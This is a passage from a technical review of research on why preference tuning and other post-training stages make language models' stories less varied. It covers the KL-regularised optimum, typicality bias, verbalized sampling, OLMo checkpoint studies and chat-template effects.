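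The researchers found this pattern in stories that Llama models, and versions of them at different stages of post-training, wrote for 100 WritingPrompts prompts. They report effect sizes, which measure a difference in units of the typical spread, and anything beyond 0.8 counts as large. Post-training lowered diversity by 3.60 when they ignored quality, but raised diversity by 1.50 when they took quality into account. A language model rated both quality and similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that such judges rate text like their own more highly, which could favour the post-trained models.

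*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that post-training increased novelty. It defines novelty as the harmonic mean of a story's quality score and its originality, which is the share of its short word sequences that never appear in the model's training data. An originality of 0.4 and a quality of 0.8 give a novelty of 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo completed children's stories, post-training raised the share of unseen five-word sequences from 37% to 42% and quality from 0.77 to 0.85.

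This result comes from a single pair of models, and it concerns novelty rather than how much the stories differ from one another. A model that gave every player the same entirely original story would get a perfect score for novelty.

The findings on quality and on sameness can both be true. Suppose a base model writes ten stories about the inn, and only three are readable, but each of those three has a different plot. An assistant writes ten readable stories that share four plots. The assistant has produced more plots worth reading, but its readable stories repeat one another. If each model wrote a hundred stories, the base model might produce thirty good plots and the assistant still only four.

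Shypula and colleagues observed the first half of this in computer code, where quality can be checked by running the output. Among programs that worked, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. They still produced more distinct working programs overall because so many more of their programs worked.

The best measure depends on the decision. A developer choosing between a base model and an assistant has to consider how many stories will be unreadable. A player choosing between today's commercial games will get readable prose from all of them, so repetition among good stories matters more. Quality-weighted scores can mislead here because better prose raises them even if every plot stays the same.

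### Alike in meaning, different in form

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, using general open-ended prompts. For each measure they found the average distance between two answers by the same model, two answers by different models, and two answers picked at random from the whole collection:

N = (random − different models) / (random − same model)

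N is 1 when an answer from a different model is as close as another answer from the same model, and 0 when it is no closer than a random answer. For embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 at random, so N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91. For the way answers open, N was 0.12. The models said similar things, but each had its own stock way of starting. If this holds for fiction, a player who switches products will get much the same story with different mannerisms.

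Embedding similarity also misses things that readers notice. In a test with 90 pairs of answers, its correlation with people's judgements of similar meaning was 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with judgements of form.

The choice of measure also affects the trend over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

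Qiu and colleagues found a similar fall in embedding distance, 10% between 2024 and 2026, across five families of open models. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the models had moved 9.6% further apart. Among the measures that changed significantly, different models became less alike on 14 of 21, and individual models became more repetitive on 17 of 22. Newer models may therefore be converging on the same broad topics while differing more in the details.

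Neither study of trends included a human baseline, and neither focused on stories. The triplet test uses stories and has a human baseline, but its newest models date from early 2026. Extending it to later models would be fairly easy, since the 44 prompts and their human stories can be reused and each new model has to write only 88 stories.

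## The coffee joke: how preference tuning concentrates probability

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all gave the same joke when asked for one about coffee. Zhang, Yu and colleagues included screenshots of the replies in a post about their paper, *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). They don't say how many times they asked, so the screenshots only illustrate the problem. In the paper, a request for a joke about cars produced the same pun, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road, five times out of five. Three stories that had to open with "Without a goodbye" all continued with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed being cold.

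Preference tuning can turn slight preferences into large differences in probability. This can explain why a model repeats the same coffee joke, even though safety gives a developer no reason to prefer one coffee joke to another.

### Reward minus a penalty

Preference tuning by reinforcement learning looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

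Here x is the prompt, which in a game includes the story so far, and y is a complete response. The average covers the responses π would write, and r(x, y) is the reward for each one. π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If the two models give every response the same probability, the divergence is 0. If the reference model opens half its stories with rain and half with a stranger, and the new model opens 90% with rain and 10% with a stranger, the divergence is 0.37. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, so a small β lets the model move further from the reference model to increase its reward.

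The model that maximises this quantity has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula from the fact that, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. So r − β log(π/π_ref) must be equal for all responses, and solving for π gives the formula. Physicists have long used the same expression, which they call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

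Comparing two responses, A and B, removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If A and B get the same reward, the last factor is 1 and they keep their old ratio. If the reference model writes nine storm stories for every ghost story, the tuned model will too, provided raters like both equally. If the rewards differ, dividing by a small β magnifies the difference, and the exponential magnifies it again.

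### How 55% becomes 98%

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the chance that a rater prefers one response:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose raters prefer the opening with rain to the one with a stranger 55% of the time, a reward difference of 0.2. If the reference model uses the two openings equally often, the optimum is as follows.

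| β | Odds of rain against stranger | Stories that open with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

The model's stories split in the same proportions as the raters when β is 1, but at 0.05 the 45% of raters who preferred the stranger almost never get a story with one.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) called this kind of loss preference collapse. Later accounts differ on when it happens. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute it to training with no KL penalty, which puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward. Zhang and colleagues cite the same research for the claim that training with the penalty amplifies majority tastes. The formula is consistent with both accounts because a weak penalty gives nearly the same result as none.

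In the formula, extra reward for happy endings has the same effect on the probabilities whether raters favoured them as safer or just enjoyed them more, so we can't tell which was the reason from a uniform set of happy endings.

### How DPO reaches the same optimum

DPO is designed to reach the same π*, and Raheja and Pochhi explain how. Rearranging the formula for the optimum expresses the reward in terms of the two models:

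r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Under Bradley-Terry, a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. DPO can therefore train the story model directly on pairs of responses, with this loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)])

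The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l. The odds of w over l have quadrupled, but the loss has only dropped to 0.63, so training keeps raising those odds.

How far it pushes depends on the data. If many raters compared the same two openings and split 55 to 45, the loss would be lowest at a finite gap. But a dataset often has only one verdict per pair, so the preference looks unanimous and a wider gap always lowers the loss. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not throughout training, which they say makes DPO more prone to overfitting than the older method.

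### When raters prefer the familiar

Small differences in reward would do less harm to variety if they were random, with rain winning on some prompts and strangers on others. Zhang and colleagues argue that they consistently favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and connect it with findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and find easy to process. They model the reward as

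r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

plus a noise term. r_true is how good the response really is, and log π_ref stands in for how typical it is, since a model trained on a great deal of text gives familiar text a higher probability. α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which makes likely responses likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

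In an invented example, a model has five equally good ways to open a story at the harbour inn, and α is four times β. Each probability is raised to the fifth power, then rescaled so the five add up to 1.

| Opening | Reference model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rain taps at the shutters | 30% | 64% |
| A stranger comes in | 25% | 26% |
| A bell rings in the harbour | 20% | 8% |
| Two sailors quarrel over cards | 15% | 2% |
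| A goat is asleep on the bar | 10% | 0.3% |

Preference tuning reduces the effective number of openings from 4.4 to 2.1, although no opening is better than another. The effect resembles lowering the temperature to 0.2, but it applies to whole responses and is built into the model, so it remains even at a temperature setting of 1.

This would also make different companies' models more alike. If two companies started with the same five probabilities, the chance of both narrators using the same opening would rise from 22.5% to 48%. Real reference models differ, but their training texts overlap, so the same coffee joke may well be the most probable one in each.

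The bias toward familiar text matters most where many answers are about equally good. Among harmless jokes or opening scenes, familiarity can determine which one gets the highest reward, whereas a wrong answer to a sum loses more reward than familiarity could add.

### Estimating the bias

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the response rated more helpful was also more probable under a base model. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response that was more typical by one standard deviation had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. The estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, when they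 used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred response was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the datasets, so the results are not purely evidence about people.

Two equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearly organised answer is more helpful than a muddled one and probably also more likely under a base model, so part of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. Correctness also means little for a story, so it can't be used to measure a story's true quality.

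The size of the estimate is harder to use than its sign, because the formula for the optimum uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the researchers estimated α from the average per token. With β at 0.1, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. For responses of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the exponent is only about 1.06. The bias could still shift probability between kinds of story. If stories about rain averaged 0.5 higher in log-probability per token than stories about goats, their reward would be 0.29 higher, and their odds would rise about 17-fold. The paper doesn't report how large such differences are. It gives good evidence that preference data favour typical text, but it doesn't show how much of the sameness in fiction this causes.

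### Collapse without biased raters

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training objective can concentrate probability even if raters don't prefer familiar text. GX-Chen and colleagues found that under common settings, training tends to aim at concentrated probabilities whichever direction of the KL divergence it uses. Many researchers had blamed the usual "reverse" direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is thought to favor a few answers, while the "forward" direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is thought to cover many.

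Their argument needs either a weak penalty or equal rewards, and the formula for the optimum shows why for the reverse direction. With a weak penalty, the response with slightly more reward gets nearly all the probability, as the rain did. With equal rewards, responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so a good but rare ghost story stays rare. Calling the second case collapse is a stretch, because tuning leaves the variety among the good answers unchanged.

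Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path training takes rather than its destination. They leave out the KL penalty and assume that each outcome has its own adjustable score, which training changes in very small steps. For two outcomes A and B they find

rate of change of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

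where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Multiplying by p gives outcomes that are already common a head start. Suppose a model writes one good ending 50% of the time, another good ending 30% and a bad one 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good endings have an advantage of 0.2. The more common one scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the other 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the first pulls ahead despite being no better.

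A KL penalty changes the objective, and a carefully tuned one can counteract the collapse. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this later in their paper, so their claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation is too strong. Their argument also depends on some outcomes being worse than others. If every ending earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change. The collapse did appear in a small experiment, where a standard reinforcement learning method put most of its probability on one of four equally rewarded areas in a grid.

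*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers a third argument, about rewards that can only be 0 or 1, as when a program checks an answer. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a hundred different correct answers. In theory, adding a KL penalty and then weakening it produces an attractive result, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. If the three valid answers had probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, they would end up at 20%, 44% and 36%, keeping the same proportions.

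Dymetman expects collapse because a real model usually can only approximate this ideal. In the paper's example, one candidate gives a valid answer 93% of the time, in close to the ideal proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. With these figures, the repetitive candidate scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.06, because the extra 5 percentage points of valid answers then outweigh the penalty. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Dymetman, also attributes lost variety in models trained to reason to the reverse KL. Stories can't be checked for validity in this way, so the argument applies to fiction only indirectly.

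*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability. The optimal model must then do the same, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential can't produce zero. This rules out total collapse, but a player would notice no difference, since the goat at the inn still has a probability of only 0.3% and appears about once in 380 games. Collapse also isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can instead be too diverse, depending on the model and the dataset.

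### Asking for the probabilities

Less common responses may still be recoverable after tuning has made one dominate. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The game requests five possible passages instead of one, each with a stated probability. The model might return rain at 0.35, a stranger at 0.25, a bell at 0.20, a quarrel at 0.12 and a goat at 0.08. The program then picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, and shows it to the player. For stranger passages, the prompt can restrict responses to those with a probability below 0.10.

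Zhang and colleagues argue that each kind of request has its own most typical answer. For "tell me a joke", it is a single joke. For "tell me five jokes", it is a list, with no indication of which jokes should come up more often. For a request for five jokes with probabilities, it is a set of weighted jokes. Their proof shows that such an answer can represent the probabilities the model learned before tuning, but not that a model will state them correctly.

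They tested this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet for US states. The probabilities it stated had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the frequencies of state names in a large collection of web text, compared with 0.44 for a plain list with each state counted equally and 16.2 for repeatedly asking for one state. Web text gives a fairly direct count of "Texas" but no such count for a scene at an inn, so the probability a model states for the scene may be little more than a guess.

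### Results on stories and dialogue

For stories, each model wrote 30 continuations of each of 100 openings. The diversity score is 100 × (1 − average embedding similarity), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality. The table gives diversity first, with quality in brackets.

| Model | One story per request | Five stories | Five stories with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (59.7) | 27.8 (54.9) | 29.2 (54.5) |
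| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 (62.2) | 26.4 (59.8) | 32.4 (58.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 (65.8) | 29.6 (66.2) | 34.6 (65.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 (63.0) | 41.8 (59.0) | 49.0 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8 (43.8) | 28.6 (38.2) | 34.8 (37.8) |

Diversity rose for every model, but about 60% of the average gain came from just asking for five stories at once. Quality fell by three to six points for every model here except Gemini. Having the models reason before writing the five stories raised diversity further for most of them and recovered some of the lost quality. Only Gemini ended up above its original quality score.

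Human raters also compared the plots of pairs of DeepSeek-R1 stories on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average rating was 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 with probabilities. The plain list had raised DeepSeek's embedding score by 17 points but barely changed the human ratings. Adding probabilities seemed to help, although the study covered only ten topics and 90 pairs.

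Verbalized sampling also made the stories that opened with "Without a goodbye" less alike. One was about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses mid-song. On poems, a post-trained Tulu model recovered about two-thirds of its base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with a quarter when asked for one poem at a time.

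The dialogue experiment is closer to interactive storytelling, because a model played a character over many turns. Another speaker tried to persuade the character to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. At each turn the model proposed several replies, and the program picked one. Across nine models, the researchers compared the donations with those of real people, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. Ordinary prompting scored 0.39, a list of replies 0.29, and verbalized sampling 0.20 or 0.25 depending on the version. In one conversation the character offered ten cents, then decided to keep the whole $2 for groceries. An ordinary prompt instead produced a polite donor who repeatedly thanked the other speaker.

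The version that ignored the stated probabilities and picked each reply with equal chance scored 0.20, while the version that used them scored 0.25. The two versions also set the number of replies differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the probabilities, but they may work mainly by prompting the model to think of less obvious replies. The words were still less varied than people's, with a distinct-1 of about 0.27 compared with 0.42.

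### Safety, cost and a later test

Verbalized sampling had little effect on how often models refused harmful requests. On 353 such requests put to six models, the average refusal rate was 98.2% with ordinary prompting and between 97.5% and 97.9% with the three versions of the method. These differences are smaller than the variation between models. The refusals became more varied, ranging from a flat no to a warning about the danger of forest fires. However, the requests were direct questions, and a player who asks for five unlikely ways to continue a torture scene might get a different result.

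Using this method in a game means a longer wait and a larger bill, because the model writes five passages for every one the player reads. Smaller models also gain less from it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions, which were less able to carry out the more complicated request well.

Having a program make the draw is probably wise. According to *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a growing body of work finds that models struggle to choose at random from a set of probabilities, even when they can describe those probabilities accurately. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states the same finding. A narrator told to make the random choice itself may therefore choose rain again.

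A later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found that verbalized sampling generally did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. On simple questions, with up to 50 answers, GPT-4o scored 68.6% for coverage with the original verbalized-sampling prompt and 68.1% when the prompt didn't ask for probabilities. With a different prompt format, asking for probabilities lowered its score from 89.8% to 84.3%. Llama 8B was an exception, as asking for probabilities in the original prompt raised its score from 72.0% to 79.2%. These results suggest that a plain list is enough for short answers. They don't show that it is enough for stories, where human raters found that a plain list made almost no difference to the plots.

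## OLMo's training checkpoints: at which stage stories lose variety

In theory, preference tuning concentrates probability on a few favoured answers. To find out how much of the sameness in real stories comes from preference tuning, researchers need to compare the same model just before and after that stage. Companies that sell closed models usually offer only the finished assistant, so an outsider who finds that it opens every story with rain can't tell which stage of training is responsible.

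The Allen Institute for AI releases the base model and training data for its OLMo models, along with a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from the end of each stage of post-training. These checkpoints have the same size, design and original training text. If the prompts also stay the same, any difference between one checkpoint and the next comes from the training in between.

Earlier researchers had compared stages mostly on other kinds of text. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models coped better with unfamiliar inputs after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after supervised fine-tuning, but gave less varied outputs. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) distinguished variety in a model's next-token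 predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and found that the two stages affected them differently. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested creative writing, along with random numbers and rock-paper-scissors, but compared base models with aligned ones rather than comparing each stage.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared stories from the training checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. For each of 53 prompts from WritingPrompts, every checkpoint generated 50 stories, each starting from the first 20 tokens of a different human story. Variety fell after supervised fine-tuning and fell more steeply after DPO. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards had little further effect.

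### Finishing other people's stories

*Narrative Flattening* examines what happens inside the stories as well as how much they differ. It uses 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 that 28 recruited writers wrote in workshops (the Tell Me a Story collection), and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Four 32-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoints then wrote the rest, five times for each cut, and the original human ending served as the baseline.

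The first measure is how much the thematic jumps between neighbouring sentences vary in size. Each jump is the distance between the two sentences' embedding vectors, and the score is the standard deviation of a story's jumps divided by their average. A story whose jumps alternate between 0.9 and 1.1 scores 0.10, close to the human average, while one whose jumps alternate between 0.92 and 1.08 scores 0.08, close to the final model's average.

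One of the researchers' examples shows a much larger gap. A snorkeller is floating on gentle waves. In the human version, the clang of the boat's bell ends the trip. In the final model's version, a shadow crosses the sand and suspense steadily builds around it. The human ending scored 0.42 and the model's scored 0.11.

A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels. The broad category "conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, while "surprise" covers surprise, curiosity, confusion and realisation. In a test against labels from GPT-5.5, the classifier chose the right broad category only 66% of the time. The researchers calculate that its errors make human and model text look more alike than they are.

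For style, a different encoder represents how a sentence is written rather than what it is about. The distance between human and model style is

distance = similarity among human sentences + similarity among model sentences − 2 × similarity between the two groups

where each similarity is an average over pairs. If the three averages are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the distance is 0.4. The researchers also averaged the style vectors within each continuation and measured how widely these averages spread from story to story. They report this variance as a multiple of the human figure.

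The results for *The New Yorker* were:

| Who wrote the ending | Unevenness of theme | Conflict | Surprise | Neutral | Distance from human style | Style variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.104 | 20.0% | 21.0% | 28.7% | – | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 46.7% | 32.5% | 13.2% | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 10.6% | 26.0% | 35.0% | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 8.4% | 13.6% | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
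| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 45.1% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Conflict fell most at supervised fine-tuning, and surprise fell most at DPO. The final model's average jump between sentences was slightly larger than the human average, so its stories changed as much overall as the human ones, but at a more even pace. Shuffling the sentences lowered the human stories' theme score by 0.023 and the final model's by only 0.005. Human writers evidently put their quiet stretches and sudden turns in a particular order, which the model mostly did not do.

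### How far to trust the base model's figures

The drop from 46.7% conflict to 7.7% is large, but the first number is doubtful. The base model's *New Yorker* endings averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human ones. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which may have made the base model's text rambling or garbled. Its style variance was 6 times the human level, but only 2.5 times when they used eight sentences per ending to allow for differences in length.

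They suggest that the base model learned its excess of emotion from the web. If so, the excess of conflict should also appear in the other two sources, but it doesn't. The base model's conflict was 12.2% in Tell Me a Story, compared with 11.2% in the human endings, and 9.7% on StoryStar, compared with 9.9%. By the last stage, it had fallen to 5.9% and 5.2%, respectively. These drops are smaller, but they are better evidence that post-training removes conflict, because the base model started near the human level.

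Other dark emotions did not disappear along with anger and disgust. Fear and nervousness made up 8.0% of sentences in the human *New Yorker* endings and 10.3% in the final model's. Sadness and loss were also more common in the model's endings (10.9%, compared with 8.6%), while warm emotions such as love and gratitude were slightly less common (5.6%, compared with 6.4%). Safety training is an obvious possible cause of the missing anger and disgust, as it is of weak villains, but training that simply made stories more pleasant would probably not increase fear and sadness or reduce warmth. The labels apply to single sentences, though, so a story full of nervous sentences may still end happily.

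The comparison closest to a player replaying a story uses the five endings each checkpoint wrote for the same opening. With the base model's spread of styles set at 1, the spread was 0.83 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after reinforcement learning. Most of the drop happened during DPO. This comparison measures only style, so the five endings could still have had different plots.

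The final model also wrote in much the same way whatever story it was continuing, although it was told to keep each story's tone and style. In the human endings, conflict and surprise together made up 41% of sentences in *The New Yorker*, 27% in Tell Me a Story and 23% on StoryStar. In the final model's endings, the figures were 21%, 20% and 17%. If a player opens a story in an unusual voice, the model may soon return to its usual style.

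### Is this just good editing?

The researchers give two reasons why this flattening is not an improvement like the ones an editor makes by cutting excess emotion and steadying an erratic draft. First, they argue that post-training overshoots, leaving the model further from human writing than the base model was, in the opposite direction. In *The New Yorker*, their figures support this only for neutral sentences, where the final model is 16.4 points above the human level and the base model was 15.5 below. For conflict, post-training moved the model closer to the human level, from 27 points too high to 12 too low. In the two amateur sources, it brought surprise close to the human level.

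The second, stronger reason is that the professionally edited *New Yorker* stories contain more conflict and surprise than the amateur ones. The model also reduces their emotional range the most. Good editing evidently doesn't require this much calm, although one magazine's taste doesn't represent all professional fiction.

The researchers measured patterns in the text and make no claim about its quality. They did not ask readers whether the patterns were noticeable. A player might find the calmer endings dull or might prefer them.

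The other main limit is that the prompt changed after the first stage. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the later checkpoints received an instruction to continue it, in a chat format. To estimate the effect, the researchers gave the base model a similar instruction in plain text. On *The New Yorker*, this alone cut its style variance from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level, measured on a matched set of stories. The prompt may therefore explain more of the change in style between the first two stages there than training does. The instruction barely affected style in the other two sources, and it did not make theme more even in any of the three. The prompt stayed the same from supervised fine-tuning onwards, so the further losses at DPO are the more reliable finding.

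The same researchers compared base models with finished assistants from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Conflict and surprise fell in all nine combinations of family and source. Style changed less consistently, and Llama's became more varied in both amateur sources.

### Two lines from one base model

The effect of a training stage depends on its data as well as its method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three lines of training that start from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model.

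The Think line is trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million answers written by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line, which answers directly, started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and went through a second round of supervised fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

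Karouzos and colleagues had 13 checkpoints answer prompts from 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. They removed any written reasoning before scoring the answers. The story score below covers 500 WritingPrompts prompts and is 1 minus the average embedding similarity.

| Checkpoint | Diversity across all tasks, as a share of the base model's | Story score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 0.540 |
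| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 0.240 |
| Think, DPO | 34% | 0.205 |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 38% | 0.199 |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 0.276 |
| Instruct, DPO | 39% | 0.225 |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 34% | 0.202 |
| RL-Zero | 93% | 0.523 to 0.546 |

Across all tasks, nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened during supervised fine-tuning. Instruct's second round of fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% to 62%, but DPO then removed most of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase largely to the wider range of sources, and advise developers who want variety not to take all their training answers from one or two models.

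The recovery was much smaller for stories. The first round of fine-tuning had lowered the score by 0.300, and the second restored only 0.036 (12%) of that. Both lines ended at about 0.20. Using more sources may still be good advice, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to make a narrator much more varied. The experiment also didn't isolate the number of sources, because the second round removed the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. A fairer test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two models and the other with answers from ten.

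Some of the variety that supervised fine-tuning removed was probably not worth having. A judge model picked stories from the finished Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The base model scored only 0.23 for variety of wording within each set of stories, compared with 0.80 for Think, and may have fallen into repetition loops, which low temperatures encourage. RL-Zero kept its variety, but the judge picked its stories over the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero's training didn't reward creative writing, so little in it would have changed the stories.

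For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could measure how much of the lost variety came from models giving fewer wrong answers and how much came from right answers becoming more alike. The second accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of following instructions but less than 10% on one of two coding tests. Stories have no right answers, so the loss can't be divided this way for them.

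These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, because supervised fine-tuning reduced variety most here, while DPO reduced it more in the work of Peeperkorn and colleagues. The amount of human text in the prompt may explain part of the difference. Karouzos and colleagues supplied only a premise. *Narrative Flattening* gave the models at least 40% of a story, which already fixed the names, the setting and much of the plot. If supervised fine-tuning mainly narrows those early choices, most of its effect would not show up when the prompt has already made them. The temperatures also differed, at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. All three groups found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards changed stories little after the earlier stages.

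None of these studies retrained a checkpoint without its safety examples. Doing so would show how much of each drop in variety safety training causes, and someone could run that experiment with OLMo's published data.

### Does the chat template do it?

A chat template is a set of markers showing where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Price of Format* that these markers themselves suppress variety. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. On three collections of story prompts, every model wrote more varied stories without it. For example, the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's stories on the ROCStory collection doubled from 0.19 to 0.38.

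The template also narrowed the range of topics. In a test with 1,024 requests for a random piece of news, the template produced mostly science stories, while the bare request also produced stories about sport, health and politics. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only some of the variety. On WritingPrompts, asking for creativity inside the template raised a smaller Llama model's score only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for a bare request.

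Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on the same data with and without a template. These are the scores for stories:

| Fine-tuned with | Prompted with | WritingPrompts | ROCStory | Story Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Template | Bare request | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.456 |
| Bare requests | Bare request | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.391 |

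On WritingPrompts, a model trained without the template markers wrote nearly as variedly as one trained with them but prompted without them. On the other two collections, its variety was much closer to that of the model trained and prompted with the template. Much of the benefit of a bare request on those two collections therefore seems to come from the mismatch between the training and prompt formats, rather than from the absence of the markers themselves. A model trained with the template learns its habits in that format, and a prompt in another format triggers them less strongly. The model trained without a template learned the same kind of habits in plain text.

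Yun and colleagues did not score a base model for variety, so their results can't show how much of the total loss the template accounts for. Peeperkorn and colleagues ran five base models and their instruction-tuned versions on the same plain-text prompt, then ran the tuned versions again with the chat template. Even without the template, the tuned models were significantly less varied than their base models, so the training itself had reduced variety. The template reduced it further on nearly every measure.

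The template also can't explain why OLMo's endings became more alike between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, since both checkpoints used the same template. However, the model's response to it can change between them. A marker affects style only after training connects it with a way of writing, and each later stage can strengthen or alter that connection.

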